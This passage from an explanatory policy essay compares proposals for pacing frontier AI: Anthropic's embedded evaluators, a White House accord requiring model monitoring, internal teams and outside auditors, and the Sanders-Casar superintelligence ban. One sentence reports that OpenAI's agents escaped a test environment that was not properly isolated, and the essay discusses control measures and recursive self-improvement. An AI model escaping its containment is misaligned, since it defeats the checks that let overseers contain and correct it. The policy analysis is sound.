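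Embedded evaluators take up little of a company's time. But when a safety practice would have required a company to fall behind, competition has tended to discourage it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival did. A race to the top therefore seems much better at spreading audits than at slowing development.

Amodei's strategy may even speed the industry up. He concedes that it works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He adds that if the strategy also works from second place, as Amodei says it does to some extent, Anthropic has less need to be first.

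### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, the title uses Trump's name for AI in general. The two-page document provides for four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

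- Controls on each frontier model monitor its capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should stop it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- A committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

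*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors up to a month before they know what the auditors should check.

The accord is not a law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft, which has its own superintelligence team, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

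Audits could still prevent accidents. A good auditor might have noticed that the test environment OpenAI's agents escaped from was not properly isolated. But the accord has no penalties, and Gan finds that it does not reduce the incentive to speed up, since a company that passes every audit gains as much as before by launching a month earlier.

Audits could slow a company down if a bad result forced it to wait. The AI Futures Project's worked example, from which Gan took his 75% risk, includes a stricter system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judged that this would lower the risk to about 40%. Both numbers are guesses, but it makes sense that a cap would lower the risk, because a company that hurried past its safety work would have to stop and catch up, and so would gain less by hurrying.

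### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Six days before the accord, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a far stricter bill. It would bar any person or company from building or deploying superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because AI that only matches human performance would count, the ban would also cover AGI.

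The bill would also pause work on less capable systems if training them took 10²⁵ operations or more. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the new department could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to staff it.

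After the pause, companies would need a federal charter. They would have to submit their plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved.

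Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a serious objection to the bill's wording. The bill bans superintelligence and any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" it. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors claim in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

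Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Read literally, though, the ban would cover a general-purpose model that a drug company relied on if it could also automate AI research. The sponsors could fix this with a narrower definition, but it would have to separate ordinary programming help from AI that designs its own successors, and in practice the two overlap a great deal.

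Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

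In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement and might attract Republican votes. That restriction is close to the speed limit in Amodei's outline, although the two men disagree about much else. The table compares the main proposals.

| | Binds every company? | Limits speed? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No, companies choose to join | No | None |
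| White House accord | No, only six signatories | No | None |
| Amodei's outline of a law | Yes, every US frontier lab | Yes | Lawsuits for harm remain possible |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Yes, within the United States | Yes, through a pause and a ban | Dissolution of companies and up to 20 years in prison |

The two measures that companies have adopted do not limit speed, and the two that would limit it are not law.

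### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share prices. The reasoning is that AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business. A more common charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, replies that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority.

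The survey has limits as a forecast because researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer questions about it, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on humanity. But neither problem would give academics a commercial motive, so the survey is decent evidence against the marketing theory.

Alexander also mentions the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio are both alarmed. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he is not worried. If warnings were mainly a way to sell AI, one would expect LeCun to sound more alarmed than the other two.

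The warnings also predate OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. He later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

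More recent events also suggest that warnings about AI are not a sales tactic. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These statements came about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading. If such warnings helped to sell shares, Anthropic would presumably have featured them in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus played the danger down.

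This evidence does not address a subtler charge from Dave Karpf. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

A company's leader can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer rules that suit the company. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Gan's model, labs would profit from a common rule that would also make everyone safer, so a proposal can help both Anthropic and the public. Some of Amodei's other positions, such as letting states pass stricter laws and leaving companies open to lawsuits, would probably cost Anthropic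 money.

Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were meant to check, and that matching its salaries might mean taking money from people who had invested in it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

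Anthropic's redactions to METR's report partly support him. Requiring evaluators by law, as Amodei also proposes, would stop a company from sending them away when they became inconvenient. It would solve the problem of pay only if the money came from somewhere else, such as a tax on the industry. Karpf would prefer that existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

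### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI could lead to more deaths if it delayed cures, as Bostrom argues. Amodei answers that progress would "still seem fast" if development were paced. The harm also depends on what is slowed. A limit on recursive self-improvement would not stop anyone from using AlphaFold or running a clinical trial, but a long pause on all large models could delay medical research that relies on them.

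The Trump administration's main objection to a slowdown is China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that Amodei would restrict China and negotiate with it at the same time. The restrictions would include export controls on chips, tighter security at American labs, and action against "distillation", in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The deal would ban some dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons, require safety tests before release, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

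Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If China is only months behind, American companies would lose their lead before that time was up, unless export controls slowed Chinese developers by about as much or China agreed to slow down too. Export controls could make a deal harder, because Chinese leaders might see pacing as another attempt to hold their country back, or easier, because they would give the United States something to offer in return. So far the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

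Competition law is an obstacle within the United States. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually raise prices and reduce choice for customers. A private deal between AI companies to delay stronger models could look like a cartel, and it would have a similar effect on customers who wanted those models. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be following the law rather than making a deal with each other.

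Verification may be a harder problem. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but if Kaplan is right about algorithms, much of the progress comes from ideas that fit in a short computer file. Within one country, embedded evaluators could watch for them. It is much harder to imagine Chinese evaluators working inside Anthropic, or American ones inside a Chinese lab, because each side would suspect the other of spying. A rule that requires safety tests before release would be easier to enforce, since foreign experts can run their own tests on any model that is on sale. But these tests could miss recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company before a model is released.
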